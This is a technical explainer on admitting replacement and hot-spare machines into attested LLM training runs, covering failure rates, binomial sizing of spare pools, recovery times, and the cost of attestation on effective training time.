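# Admitting replacement nodes and hot spares into an attested training run

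## What happens when a machine fails in an attested training run?

Training a large language model occupies thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) for weeks or months, and some of the machines that hold them break during that time. Operators keep spare machines to replace those that the job can no longer use. Recovery is routine work. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3 run, on 16,384 GPUs, was interrupted every 2.78 hours on average.

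In an attested training run, a machine must prove what hardware it has and what software it runs before it can take part. This procedure, called attestation, relies on a signature rooted in the machine's hardware, and only a machine that passes receives the cryptographic keys to the model's weights and the training data. A model's owner may want attestation when someone else owns the machines, or when the owner would rather not have to trust every administrator. There is time for the procedure before a run starts, but after a failure thousands of GPUs sit idle until the replacement is ready, which gives the operator a strong reason to cut the procedure short.

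### How a synchronous job holds together

A large model doesn't fit on one GPU, so the training software divides the model and the data among many GPUs. Each GPU process has a rank, a numbered position in the job that determines which part of the model and data it handles. In a job of 1,024 GPUs, with eight in each of 128 machines, machine 57 runs ranks 456 to 463 if machines and ranks are numbered from zero.

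*PHOENIX* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides each training iteration into five steps: reading data, running it forward through the model, computing gradients (the directions in which the parameters should change), exchanging the gradients, and updating the parameters. The exchange is a collective operation, which a group cannot finish until every member has contributed its part. A rank belongs to several groups. Some of its partners hold slices of the same layers, some hold earlier or later layers, and some hold a copy of the same part of the model and train it on other data. Because of these exchanges, one slow machine delays the whole cluster and one failed machine stops it (Lao, Gao and colleagues, 2024, *TrainMover*).

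The job regularly saves a checkpoint so that it doesn't have to restart from the beginning. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters and the optimiser state, meaning the running statistics that the training algorithm keeps for each parameter.

### One failure, from fault to resumption

Suppose a GPU on machine 57 has a memory error that its hardware cannot correct, and rank 459 crashes. The other ranks continue to their next collective operation and wait there.

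Unlike most crashes, a hang leaves no error message, and the job may stall until a communication timeout expires. The PHOENIX system monitors for both kinds of failure using heartbeats from each node and timeouts in the communication library. When it detects a failure, it intercepts the error to keep the whole job from ending and holds the surviving ranks at a barrier.

The operator's software must then find the machine at fault. Some errors, such as a GPU that has disappeared, identify the machine directly, and ByteDance's system evicts it (removes it from the run) without further tests. When ranks hang, the system collects stack traces, which record the functions that each process is executing. It treats the most common traces as healthy and looks for the group shared by the processes with unusual ones. It evicts every machine in that group, because losing a few good machines is less wasteful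 than a long diagnosis. In one hang that Wan and colleagues describe, the system evicted six machines, and several days of stress tests later traced the fault to two of them. A single fault can therefore require several replacements at once.

Some failures don't require a replacement machine. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) separates failures after which training can resume on the same hardware from those that need a reset, a repair or a new machine. In 19 large jobs at ByteDance, retrying resolved 22.7% of failures. This section assumes that retrying can't fix machine 57.

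The job could in principle go on with 127 machines. Lao and colleagues explain that operators prefer to replace the missing one because they tune the division of the model to a particular number of GPUs, and a new division can run out of memory or leave GPUs idle. So a spare takes over ranks 456 to 463. In NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library, the application assigns ranks to processes, and NVIDIA's *Usage Guide* for its restart software describes how surviving processes receive new ranks so that the sequence has no gaps. A rank is therefore a position and can't serve as an identity, so the other processes can't determine from the number 459 which machine now holds that rank.

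The spare needs two kinds of state, which Kim and colleagues call process state and model state. Process state is what a program builds as it starts, such as memory buffers, a working context on each GPU, and connections to other ranks. Communication libraries fix a group's membership when they create it, so replacing one member normally means tearing down and rebuilding every group. TrainMover instead changes only the connections to the old and new machines.

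A spare needs both parts of the model state, the parameters and the optimiser state. It can copy the parameters from another rank that trains the same part of the model on different data. Jobs often split the optimiser state among such ranks to save memory, so there is no second copy and the spare has to load its share from a checkpoint. ByteDance backs up each rank's checkpoints in the memory and on the disks of machines outside that rank's groups, so that evicting a whole group does not destroy them. All ranks then resume training from the same saved iteration and recompute whatever came after it. The interruption lasted under 30 seconds in Lao and colleagues' tests with a prepared spare, and often more than ten minutes in the ordinary failovers that Wan and colleagues observed at 10,000 GPUs.

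### Cold, warm and hot spares

How much work remains after the failure depends on what the spare has already done.

A cold spare has no job environment. *AIReSim* (2026), a simulator of cluster reliability, models a similar pool of servers, which run other jobs until the training job preempts and provisions them. A warm spare already has the environment and waits to be used. ByteDance's standby machines, for example, check their own health, install the job's software image, download its libraries and then sleep at low power.

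A hot spare has also initialised its training process. TrainMover's standby loads a checkpoint and runs a practice iteration, using recorded messages in place of live ones from the other ranks, so that its GPU contexts and compiled GPU programs exist before anything fails. Because nobody knows in advance which machine it will replace, it runs this iteration for up to three roles, covering the first, middle and last layers of the model. It receives its actual rank and the current model state only at promotion, when it becomes a working member of the run. Some connections also can't be made until then.

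Terms for spares vary. NVIDIA's *Inprocess Restart* documentation lists "pre-allocated and pre-initialized reserve workers", which are hot spares in the sense used here, while an NVIDIA configuration page uses "warm reserves" for any ranks outside the active workload. QNX's *Cold, warm, and hot standby* places the three on a spectrum of recovery time. For an attested run, sorting spares by the preparation they have completed is more useful, because some of that preparation requires keys.

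### What attestation adds to the machine

An attested job relies on two hardware protection modes, the confidential virtual machine and GPU confidential mode. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX provide confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates from the host's operator. GPU confidential mode closes the GPU's protected memory to the host and encrypts data crossing the link between processor and GPU. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) report that the two modes together add 10 to 13% overhead to training on one host with eight GPUs. They did not measure the overhead that a replacement would add through attestation, starting the virtual machine and traffic between hosts.

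While the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a cryptographic hash, called a measurement, of the firmware, the operating system kernel and the other software that it loads. Any change to that software changes the hash. The admission policy is the set of rules that a machine must satisfy before it may join the run and receive its keys. It lists the accepted measurements, known as reference values.

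This hash does not cover software loaded after boot, which can include the container image with the training code. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) addresses this gap for clusters that run Kubernetes, the widely used software that assigns work to machines. In its design, a component covered by the hash checks every container image and refuses any that the policy has not authorised. All three authors work for the company that develops C8s, and the paper describes the architecture more than it tests it.

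Evidence is the signed report a machine produces for attestation. The verifier is the service that checks evidence against the admission policy, and the key broker is the service that releases a secret once the verifier accepts the evidence. In C8s, one service does both jobs.

### The same failure in an attested job

Machine 57 fails again, this time in an attested run. Detection and location go as before. Eviction now has a second purpose, since the surviving machines must also stop accepting machine 57 as a trusted peer. The spare goes through these additional steps:

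1. It boots a confidential virtual machine with its eight GPUs in confidential mode, and the processor measures the software. The operator has to plan for this launch, because a GPU in confidential mode serves one confidential virtual machine at a time.
2. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number for one use, and the spare returns evidence that includes it. The processor signs one report and each GPU signs its own. *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for confidential AI on processors and GPUs, gives the GPU's part: during boot the GPU derives a signing key from measurements of its hardware, and an identity key embedded in the device certifies that signing key.
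3. The verifier checks the signatures back to the manufacturer, the nonce, the measurement and the firmware version.
4. The key broker decides on each key. C8s sets three conditions: the machine's measurement and firmware pass, the container image has authorisation, and the policy for this particular key permits release to this combination. In *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), the broker also binds the disk key to the virtual machine that requested it, so that no other machine can use a copy.
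5. The spare presents a certificate, which it received on the strength of the verification, and checks the certificates of its peers. Only then should it enter the communication groups and receive model state over the network.

The fifth step has the least ready-made support for training. C8s routes ordinary TCP traffic through an encrypting proxy, but large jobs move gradients by remote direct memory access, in which network cards read and write GPU memory directly. These transfers would bypass such a proxy. Asad and Grunseid leave this traffic out of their measurements and call it structurally harder under confidential mode. Changing membership is a separate difficulty. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026) says that existing solutions have not fully resolved attestation for workloads that Kubernetes schedules, scales and moves.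 Replacing a node is a small case of that problem.

If the spare begins these steps only after the failure, all of them lie on the critical path, meaning the job must wait for them. A warm or hot spare could complete most of them earlier. But TrainMover's standby, for example, loads a checkpoint for its rehearsal, so an attested version would hold model weights and their decryption key for as long as it sat idle.

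A restart on the same hardware raises a smaller version of the same problem. If only the training process stopped, the virtual machine still has its keys in memory. If the virtual machine stopped, the keys are lost, and the machine has to attest again just as a new machine would.

### Whom the policy guards against

Asad and colleagues distrust the infrastructure operator, the cluster administrator and any tampered machine, and this distrust extends to the staff of the company whose workload it is. The operator controls the host and its hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, and could read the memory of an ordinary virtual machine. The administrator controls scheduling, and could start an unapproved program beside the training process or steer the job towards a machine they choose. A tampered machine runs altered firmware or software and tries to join as a spare. Asad and colleagues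 trust the hardware makers, the measured code and the verifier, itself an attested service that a person checks by hand when the cluster first starts.

They also trust whoever has physical access to the machines. In a public cloud, this means trusting a company to guard the building but not to run the hypervisor. This is a large concession, because current designs are vulnerable to attackers who can reach the running hardware, as shown by TEE.Fail, Battering RAM and BadRAM, attacks from 2024 and 2025 that the paper itself cites. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) attributes the weakness to manufacturers' choice to favour low overhead over physical resistance. A spare with a probe on its memory bus might therefore well pass verification, even though one with altered firmware should fail.

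The protection also does not cover bugs in the training code, some side-channel attacks (which infer secrets from timing or memory access patterns), or ordinary malfunctions. A genuine GPU running approved software can return wrong numbers without reporting an error, so a spare needs health checks as well as attestation. ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find the machines responsible for such a fault.

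The most important omission is availability. An operator can switch machines off, cut the network or decline to start a spare, and encrypted memory does not prevent any of this. For many services the damage is limited, because if the C8s verifier goes down, existing members keep working until their certificates expire and only new members have to wait. In a synchronous job, however, the other 127 machines may be waiting for the new one, so a verifier outage during a replacement halts the whole job. An operator who cannot read the weights can still stop the run, and can also choose when to force a replacement.

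### The test for a replacement

A replacement is admitted safely if it meets every condition that the first machines met, as those conditions stand at the moment of promotion.

This rules out a lighter procedure for emergencies. If the operator keeps a separate list for spares that accepts an older GPU driver, a machine running that driver fails the test even if the evidence for the driver is genuine.

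The moment of promotion matters because policies change during a long run. Wan and colleagues counted 9,582 manual restarts for code or data changes on ByteDance's platform in three months, and in an attested run new code requires new reference values. The minimum firmware version may also rise when a manufacturer fixes a flaw. A spare that passed in the first week and is promoted in the sixth may therefore match values that the policy no longer accepts. C8s already handles existing members in a similar way, since their certificates expire and a machine gets a new one only after the verifier has checked it again under the current rules. Until its certificate expires, a surviving machine may be working under an older approval that a replacement could no longer get.

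Updating a value in the policy is different from dropping a condition. When the model's owner approves a new kernel, the new hash replaces the old one and the spare must match it. If someone deletes the requirement for GPU confidential mode because the only free machine lacks it, that machine joins without meeting a condition that the first machines met, so it fails the test no matter how recent the policy file is. Taking an hour to attest a spare does not make its admission less safe, but it lowers the effective training time, which is the share of elapsed time in which the run makes new progress.

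## How often are machines replaced, and how many spares does a run need?

A run needs enough spares to replace the machines it loses before new spares are ready. Most published figures are counts of interruptions, many of which don't remove a machine from the run, so anyone sizing a pool of spares has to estimate the number of replacements from these counts.

### How often large runs stop

The best-known figures come from Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). During 54 days of training on up to 16,384 GPUs, the job stopped 466 times. Of these stops, 47 were for planned work such as firmware upgrades and dataset changes. The other 419 were unexpected, an average of about one every 3.1 hours. Wan and colleagues give 2.78 hours as the time between hardware failures, but that interval matches all 466 stops, including the planned ones and 54 caused by software bugs.

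The paper's counts are safer to use than its percentages. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the 419 unexpected interruptions, which is 35.3%, but the paper lists 30.1%. The same error lowers its total for all GPU problems to 58.7%, when the counts give 64% (268 of 419).

Meta has since published figures for larger jobs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists 678 unexpected interruptions in a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs, an average of 2.3 per 1,000 servers a day. With eight GPUs in each server, that is about nine a day, or one every 2.6 hours. At that rate, 678 interruptions would take roughly ten weeks. The job used twice as many GPUs as Llama 3's but stopped only a little more often, because the daily rate per 1,000 servers had fallen from 3.8 to 2.3.

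Faulty GPU computation, formerly the leading cause of interruptions, had dropped to fourth, with 50. Salpekar and colleagues attribute the drop to fixing particular faults and aggressively isolating malfunctioning GPUs. Isolation prevents interruptions by removing machines earlier, so a falling interruption rate doesn't necessarily mean a run needs fewer replacements.

For 100,000 GPUs, the same paper gives one failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. That is nearly three times as many as the rate at 32,000 GPUs implies. At that rate, 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs (12,500 servers) would stop about 29 times a day, or every 50 minutes. The paper calls the 18-minute figure an estimate in its introduction and production data later on.

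An older Meta study, *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025), may explain the difference. It analysed 11 months of data from two research clusters and found 6.50 failures per 1,000 servers a day on the larger and 2.34 on the smaller. At 12,500 servers, the higher rate works out to one failure almost exactly every 18 minutes, so the 2026 figure may derive from it, though the match could be a coincidence.

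| Source | System | Failures or interruptions per 1,000 servers a day | Interval at 12,500 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,384 GPUs | 3.8 | 30 minutes |
| Salpekar and colleagues | 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 | 50 minutes |
| Salpekar and colleagues | 100,000 GPUs | 6.4 | 18 minutes |
| Kokolis and colleagues | larger research cluster | 6.5 | 18 minutes |
| Kokolis and colleagues | smaller research cluster | 2.34 | 49 minutes |

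These rates don't all count the same events. The two training reports include software bugs, while Kokolis and colleagues count unresponsive servers and failed jobs that they could attribute to hardware. Their data support the assumption that failures rise in proportion to the number of servers, but only for jobs of up to about 4,000 GPUs. They used the higher rate to project a failure every 1.8 hours at 16,384 GPUs, but failures were considerably less frequent in the Llama 3 run. The 18-minute figure therefore seems more suitable for pessimistic planning than for forecasting.

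### Which interruptions need a new machine

Kim and colleagues compare the 22.7% of failures that retrying resolved at ByteDance with a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the training processes could resolve 73%. The two numbers don't measure quite the same thing. ByteDance's system retries only when its checks and diagnostic tests implicate no machine, and some of the machines it evicts might have worked again after a restart. The 22.7% therefore depends on ByteDance's policy as well as its hardware, whereas the 73% is the share of failures that a restart could have fixed in a much smaller system.

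Wan and colleagues give part of the remaining breakdown. Evicting machines directly resolved 32.5% of failures, and returning to older code resolved 9.2%. Another 1.2% required the system to replay the job on groups of machines until it found the bad one. About a third of all failures fall outside the reported categories. The share of failures that led to a replacement is therefore between 34%, if none of that third did, and 68%, if all of it did.

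Applying those shares to Meta's rates gives 10 to 55 failures a day in which a run on 100,000 GPUs loses a machine. The range is wide mainly because of the disagreement over the failure rate.

Some failures in an attested run require a machine to reboot but may not require a spare. Salpekar and colleagues attribute 39 of the 678 interruptions to faults in the operating system kernel, which rebooting the server usually cleared, and another 38 to system reboots, together 11% of the total. These failures add to the verifier's work even when no spare is used, because a rebooted machine must attest again.

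Retrying on the same machine saves spares, but a bad machine can fail repeatedly. In the 32,000-GPU job, seven servers caused all 37 interruptions from numerical errors and silent data corruption. Replacing those servers early could have prevented most of the interruptions, but finding the cause took from several hours to several days. Kokolis and colleagues describe a 1,024-GPU job that restarted 35 times after a node failure, displacing other jobs 548 times. The operators of their clusters aim never to let the same bad server fail a second job, which uses more spares than retrying but avoids such repeated restarts.

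### Sizing the pool

Wan and colleagues size ByteDance's pool from the chance that several machines fail on the same day. They estimate the daily failure rate of a single machine from past data and assume that machines fail independently. The number of failures in a day then follows a binomial distribution, the same distribution that gives the number of heads in a series of tosses of a biased coin. For N machines, each with a daily failure probability p, the chance of exactly i failures is

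P(i) = C(N, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i machines from N. The pool size is the 99th percentile of this distribution, meaning the smallest number of spares that covers at least 99% of days.

Take 1,024 machines and assume a daily failure rate of 0.12% for each. The expected number of failures is 1,024 × 0.0012, or 1.23 a day. Adding up the probabilities gives:

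- no failures on 29.2% of days
- at most one on 65.2%
- at most two on 87.3%
- at most three on 96.4%
- at most four on 99.2%

A run with 1,024 machines needs four spares, because three would cover fewer than 99% of days. With 128 machines, the expected number of replacements is 0.15 a day. One spare would cover 98.9% of days, just under the target, so the run needs two. Eight times as many machines therefore need only twice as many spares.

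These results agree with the paper's table, which lists two spares for 128 machines, two for 256, three for 512 and four for 1,024. The paper doesn't give the failure rate behind the table, but if the window is one day, only a rate between about 0.117% and 0.125% reproduces all four entries. Each of those machines has 16 NVIDIA L20 GPUs, so the rate may not apply to other hardware.

Two ByteDance production runs offer a rough check on the assumed rate of 1.2 per 1,000 machines a day. A three-month run on 9,600 GPUs in 1,200 machines had 175 incidents, and the system resolved 143 of them by evicting machines and restarting. That is about 1.3 such incidents per 1,000 machines a day. A one-month run on the same cluster had 80, or about 2.2.

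A pool sized from a long-term average can still be too small in a bad month. On the larger research cluster that Kokolis and colleagues studied, the 30-day average ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day. If every failure needed a replacement, the 99th-percentile rule would give seven spares for 1,024 machines at the low rate and 28 at the high one. A driver bug and a handful of servers with bad network links caused some of the changes. New health checks also raised the measured rate by revealing faults that earlier checks had missed. An operator would do better to recalculate the pool size from recent data than to fix it at the start of the run.

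### Slower replenishment

A one-day window assumes that the operator can replace each used spare within a day. ByteDance starts preparing a new standby as soon as the pool shrinks. If a failure takes out more machines than the pool holds, the job waits while the system prepares the rest. When preparation takes minutes, sizing the pool for a whole day's failures is cautious.

In an attested run, fewer machines can refill the spare pool, because each candidate must also satisfy the admission policy. If attestation adds only a few minutes, the pool can stay the same size. It must be larger if the operator first has to update firmware, wait for a repair, or find a suitable machine in a cluster where most don't qualify.

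The calculation changes only in its window. If refilling takes T days, the pool must cover the failures of T days, so the expected number becomes N × p × T. At the same rate of 0.12% a day, the 99th percentile gives these pool sizes:

| Time to replace a used spare | Expected failures, 1,024 machines | Spares for 1,024 machines | Spares for 128 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.23 | 4 | 2 |
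| 2 days | 2.46 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 days | 3.69 | 9 | 3 |
| 7 days | 8.60 | 16 | 4 |

A week's delay in refilling quadruples the larger pool. Doubling the failure rate has nearly the same effect as doubling the delay, so at Meta's rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, a run of 1,024 machines would need about seven spares even if the pool were refilled within a day.

Small operators may keep more spares than the one-day rule gives. *LLM360 K2* (2025), a report on an openly documented language model, describes a run on 480 GPUs in 60 machines, with four spare machines. Hardware problems occurred almost every week. At one failure a week, the one-day rule would give one spare, but four could keep the run at full size for about a month without repairs.

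### Failures that come together

The binomial rule assumes that machines fail independently, which Wan and colleagues justify by noting that simultaneous failures of several machines are extremely rare. But they also evict a whole group of machines after a hang, which weakens the assumption. In a 9,600-GPU job, such a group has eight machines, usually with only one or two faulty. The 99th-percentile rule gives that job five spares at a rate of 0.12%, so one group eviction can use up all the spares and leave the run three machines short.

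The stack-trace analysis that leads to these group evictions resolved 15 incidents in the three-month run and nine in the one-month run, so such evictions are not rare. Healthy machines evicted with the group can return after testing, but in an attested run they would have to attest again. An operator who uses group eviction should therefore size the spare pool by the number of machines evicted, not the number that fail, and keep at least enough spares to replace one group.

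A failed switch can take out many more machines. In their recovery tests, Wan and colleagues simulate a switch failure that takes out 32. If 1,024 machines failed independently at a rate of 0.12% a day, the chance of losing exactly 32 in one day would be about 1 in 10³³, so they add the switch failure to their average separately, with a weight of 1%. The pool of four replaces only an eighth of the lost machines, and the job has to wait for 28 more.

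Lao and colleagues report that Alibaba reserves 6% of its GPUs as backup in each segment of its training network. For 1,024 machines, 6% is about 61 spares, compared with ByteDance's four. That would be enough to replace 32 machines lost in a switch failure, if the spares don't depend on the same switch. For 128 machines, 6% is about eight spares. A percentage reserve therefore may not cover a switch failure in a small cluster, and in a large one it provides far more spares than individual failures require.

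Reserving spares in each segment requires more of them, because a spare in one segment can't cover a failure in another. If an operator divides 1,024 machines into eight segments of 128 and applies ByteDance's rule to each, the total is 16 spares instead of four. Keeping spares nearby matters because a distant replacement could slow the whole job. On the network that Salpekar and colleagues describe, latency between GPUs is seven times higher across racks than within one, and 30 times higher across buildings.

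Network design can also limit how many machines a failure disconnects. In Llama 3's cluster, each top-of-rack switch, which connects the machines in one rack to the rest of the network, served only two servers. Alibaba's network links each machine to two such switches, so a single failed link doesn't cause a severe loss of connectivity (Qian, Zhai and Cao, 2025, *HPN*). The second switch should also keep the machines reachable if the first one fails.

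Attestation makes all spares depend on the same policy, however they are cabled. If the policy stops accepting a firmware version, every spare running it becomes unusable at once, and the pool can fall to zero without any hardware fault.

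## How much time does recovery leave for attestation?

Even with a full pool of spares, training stops while a spare takes over. Attestation lowers effective training time only if it lengthens this pause. An ordinary restart takes several minutes, and much of attestation can run during that time. The fastest systems resume within 20 to 40 seconds, so there is almost no other recovery work for attestation to run alongside.

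### An ordinary restart

Lao and colleagues obtained average restart times for 8,192-GPU jobs from a large cloud provider:

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Stop the job and clean up | 0.52 |
| Reschedule (remove faulty machines, choose replacements, prepare their environment) | 1.50 |
| Initialise: load the checkpoint | 1.56 |
| Initialise: set up communication groups | 1.09 |
| Initialise: warm up | 1.80 |
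| Total | 6.47 |

Initialisation takes 4.45 minutes, more than two thirds of the total. Its warm-up step creates the GPU contexts, allocates memory, compiles GPU programs and starts the data loader. Every machine repeats initialisation, even if only one is new.

These times don't include finding the machine that failed. At ByteDance, failures with a clear error message take about a minute to detect and another 2 to 15 minutes to locate (Wan and colleagues). Hangs can take much longer, and engineers there once spent more than an hour and a half diagnosing one by hand.

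The total also leaves out the work that the job must repeat after it resumes. *FFTrainer* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system for fast recovery, puts the usual interval between checkpoints at 30 minutes, so a failure destroys 15 minutes of work on average.

Larger jobs take longer to restart. Salpekar and colleagues found that starting all the connections in NCCL took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000, so six times as many GPUs needed almost twelve times as long. Meta had already modified the library to start faster. Zhao and colleagues cite 1,000 seconds for only 2,048 GPUs with standard PyTorch and NCCL.

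Two other steps added minutes to Meta's restarts. Finding a replacement took up to five minutes when the job returned all its GPUs to the scheduler, and far less when it had standbys. The first training step after a restart took several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step. Altogether, a synchronous restart took up to 10 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. The largest experiments were too expensive to repeat, so chance may account for some of the differences between scales.

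### What a hot spare does in advance

A warm spare shortens rescheduling. A hot spare also completes most of the warm-up early, which is harder because training frameworks do much of it implicitly during the first iteration, and that iteration normally needs messages from the other ranks. In one of Lao and colleagues' tests of a 10-billion-parameter model, the first iteration took about 44 seconds, roughly six times as long as usual, and the job needed about 150 seconds of warm-up to reach a steady speed.

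TrainMover's practice iteration gets round the missing messages as follows:

1. When the job first starts, a piece of software between PyTorch and the communication library records the results of collective operations on a few chosen ranks. It stops after one or a few iterations, so later training runs at normal speed.
2. The standby loads a checkpoint and runs one iteration by itself. When the training code requests data from another machine, the software supplies a recorded result. It skips operations that only send data or wait for other ranks. GPUs inside the standby communicate as usual.
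3. At promotion, the current model state overwrites the practice state, so the practice has no effect on the model.

The recordings have to contain real values, because zeros could produce invalid numbers or trigger checks in the training code. They take up less than 300 GB for a model of 5.12 trillion parameters.

In an attested run, the operator would have to protect these recordings like a checkpoint, because the job computed them from the model and the training data. A standby must therefore pass attestation before it can practise with them, which means passing before the failure occurs.

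TrainMover also prepares most of the communication setup in the background. In Lao and colleagues' test with the 5.12-trillion-parameter model, an ordinary restart took about 221 seconds. Copying the model state directly from the departing machine eliminated checkpoint loading, which had taken 47% of that time. Early communication setup reduced another part of the restart from 51 seconds to 7, and the practice iteration removed the warm-up, leaving 16 seconds in total. The departing machine was still working in this test, but it wouldn't be after a crash.

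Kim and colleagues measured how much work is left for a prepared spare after it receives its rank, in a system that keeps checkpoints in memory. On 64 A100 GPUs, preparing the spares cut initialisation and checkpoint loading from 59 seconds to 35. The job then took another 53 seconds to recompute lost work, for a total of 88 seconds. They use this as the baseline for their system, Leto, which recovers faster but only on the original hardware, so its times don't apply to replacements.

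### How fast the prepared systems are

None of the times below includes attestation.

| Source | Scale of the test | Time lost | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lao and colleagues (TrainMover) | 1,024 GPUs | under 20 s for planned moves, under 30 s for failures | fault located instantly |
| Xie and colleagues (PHOENIX) | 32 to 512 GPUs | 17.1 to 29.8 s | injected faults, spares reserved |
| Zhao and colleagues (FFTrainer) | 128 GPUs | 29 s | software images already on the machines |
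| Kim and colleagues (baseline) | 64 GPUs | 88 s | includes 53 s of recomputation |
| Salpekar and colleagues | 98,000 GPUs | about 3 min | one run, one group of GPUs stopped on purpose |

TrainMover's downtime rose by no more than 10 seconds between 32 and 1,024 GPUs. Restarting the job with Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework, took nearly 300 seconds at 1,024 GPUs. Lao and colleagues project TrainMover's savings for up to 128,000 GPUs by assuming that its downtime stays constant. They argue that this assumption is reasonable because only the connections to the old and new machines change, but they haven't tested it at that scale.

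PHOENIX repeats at most one training step after a failure, because it copies the optimiser state to another machine during every iteration. Xie and colleagues triggered faults with timers during live training and had spare nodes waiting. Recovery took under 40 seconds in all their tests, while restarting from a checkpoint took 150 seconds on average. Model size made little difference, but rebuilding the communication groups took longer as the cluster grew. If recovery time kept rising by the same average amount each time the cluster doubled, it would reach about 46 seconds at 16,384 GPUs. Meta's NCCL measurements suggest that the growth could be steeper in very large jobs.

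FFTrainer saves time by separating a machine's role in training from its network rank, so a replacement can load its part of the model while connecting to the other machines. Zhao and colleagues report a reduction from about 1,000 seconds to 29. Elsewhere in the paper they call the improvement almost tenfold, which doesn't fit those numbers.

ByteDance's results come closest to everyday operation. In a test on 16,384 GPUs, warm standbys made recovery up to 10.87 times as fast. A three-month production run on 9,600 GPUs reached 97% effective training time. The other 3% is about 65 hours, or roughly 22 minutes for each of the run's 175 incidents if they account for all the lost time. This is far more than the 20 to 40 seconds that the controlled tests suggest, because the lost time also includes finding the fault and repeating work. Adding a minute of attestation to each incident would increase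 the loss by less than 5%.

### What a minute of attestation costs

Let M be the average elapsed time from one failure to the next, and D the average time lost to each failure. The effective training time is then

E = (M − D) / M = 1 − D/M

If attestation lengthens each recovery by a, then E falls by a/M. In the Llama 3 run, M was 3.1 hours, or 186 minutes, so one added minute lowers E by 1/186, about 0.5 percentage points. At one failure every 18 minutes, the pessimistic figure for 100,000 GPUs, the reduction is 1/18, or 5.6 points.

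| Average time between failures | Cost of 10 added seconds | Cost of 60 added seconds | Cost of 5 added minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours | 0.09 points | 0.54 points | 2.7 points |
| 50 minutes | 0.33 points | 2.0 points | 10 points |
| 18 minutes | 0.93 points | 5.6 points | 28 points |

Kim and colleagues similarly calculate that, with their 88-second baseline, recovery would consume about 10.6% of the time on 131,072 GPUs, given a projected failure every 0.23 hours.

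The formula assumes that every failure requires attestation on the critical path, that all GPUs wait for it, and that each recovery ends before the next failure. It also assumes that M stays the same when recovery takes longer.

The first assumption is too pessimistic. Between 34% and 68% of failures at ByteDance led to a replacement. If only those failures require attestation, spending 60 seconds on each reduces the share of time spent training by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points at one failure every 3.1 hours, and by 1.9 to 3.8 points at one every 18 minutes. Machines that reboot and attest again would add to this loss.

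The assumption about M matters mainly in very large jobs; at one failure every 3.1 hours, it hardly affects the result. Xie and colleagues use a different formula, in which the average time to failure counts only training time and recovery time is added to it. Suppose that each 18-minute cycle consists of 8 minutes of training and 10 of recovery, and that machines fail only while training. An extra minute of recovery then lowers the effective training time from 8/18 to 8/19, a loss of 2.3 percentage points instead of 5.6. Machines can also fail while idle, so the real loss probably lies between the two.

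Losing 0.54% of the GPU time on 16,384 GPUs is equivalent to leaving 88 of them, or eleven machines, idle, and losing 5.6% on 100,000 GPUs is equivalent to leaving 5,600 idle. An operator can compare these numbers with the hardware needed to keep a few more spares that have already attested. Lao and colleagues make a similar comparison for recovery in general, calculating that using one standby to shorten recovery from 4.45 minutes to 20 seconds at 32,000 GPUs is worth as much as adding about 2,400 GPUs. Failures are rarer in a job of about 1,000 GPUs, and there they project that an idle standby would waste slightly more GPU time than two older systems that keep none.

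Infrequent checkpoints can take up far more training time than attestation. Zhao and colleagues calculate the losses from recovery and from repeated work separately, and attestation adds only to the first. At one failure every 3.1 hours, repeating 15 minutes of work reduces productive training time by 8.1 percentage points. Saving checkpoints twice as often would halve this loss, provided the saves themselves didn't slow training. That would save about seven times as much time as a one-minute attestation takes.

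The problem is more severe at 100,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues estimate 44% effective training time for a synchronous job that stalls for 10 of every 18 minutes. This excludes repeated work, which Xie and colleagues put at about 16.7 minutes per failure for a job that saves every 100 steps, or about 33 minutes at 20 seconds per step. At that scale, such a job would often fail again before reaching its next checkpoint, and faster attestation couldn't prevent that.

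### When only one replica waits

Meta's fault-tolerant design divides the GPUs into replicas, each of which holds a complete copy of the model and trains it on different data. When a machine fails, only its replica stops for the full recovery, and the others continue training while it rebuilds.

Salpekar and colleagues tested recovery once on 98,000 GPUs, in 12 replicas of 8,192. When they killed a replica, the whole job stalled for about three minutes. Detecting the failure by timeout took 60 seconds, and repeating the interrupted step took about 20. A feature that smooths changes in power use and a software bug each added 45 seconds. The team had fixed the bug and had a remedy for the power-smoothing delay. It expected these changes to shorten the stall to about 1.5 minutes but had not repeated the test. When the replica rejoined, the job stalled again for about 100 seconds.

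The paper gives the total stall as about three minutes, down from 10 for a synchronous restart, but the two measured stalls add up to about 4 minutes 40 seconds. Three minutes is roughly what would remain if both remedies work as expected.

From the three-minute figure, Salpekar and colleagues calculate that effective training time would rise from 44% to 80%. In each 18-minute cycle, all twelve replicas train for 8 minutes, eleven train for 7 minutes, and the job stalls for 3:

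(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

The paper prints 11/18 where this formula has 11/12, but 11/18 would give only 68%. With the measured stalls, the result is about 72%.

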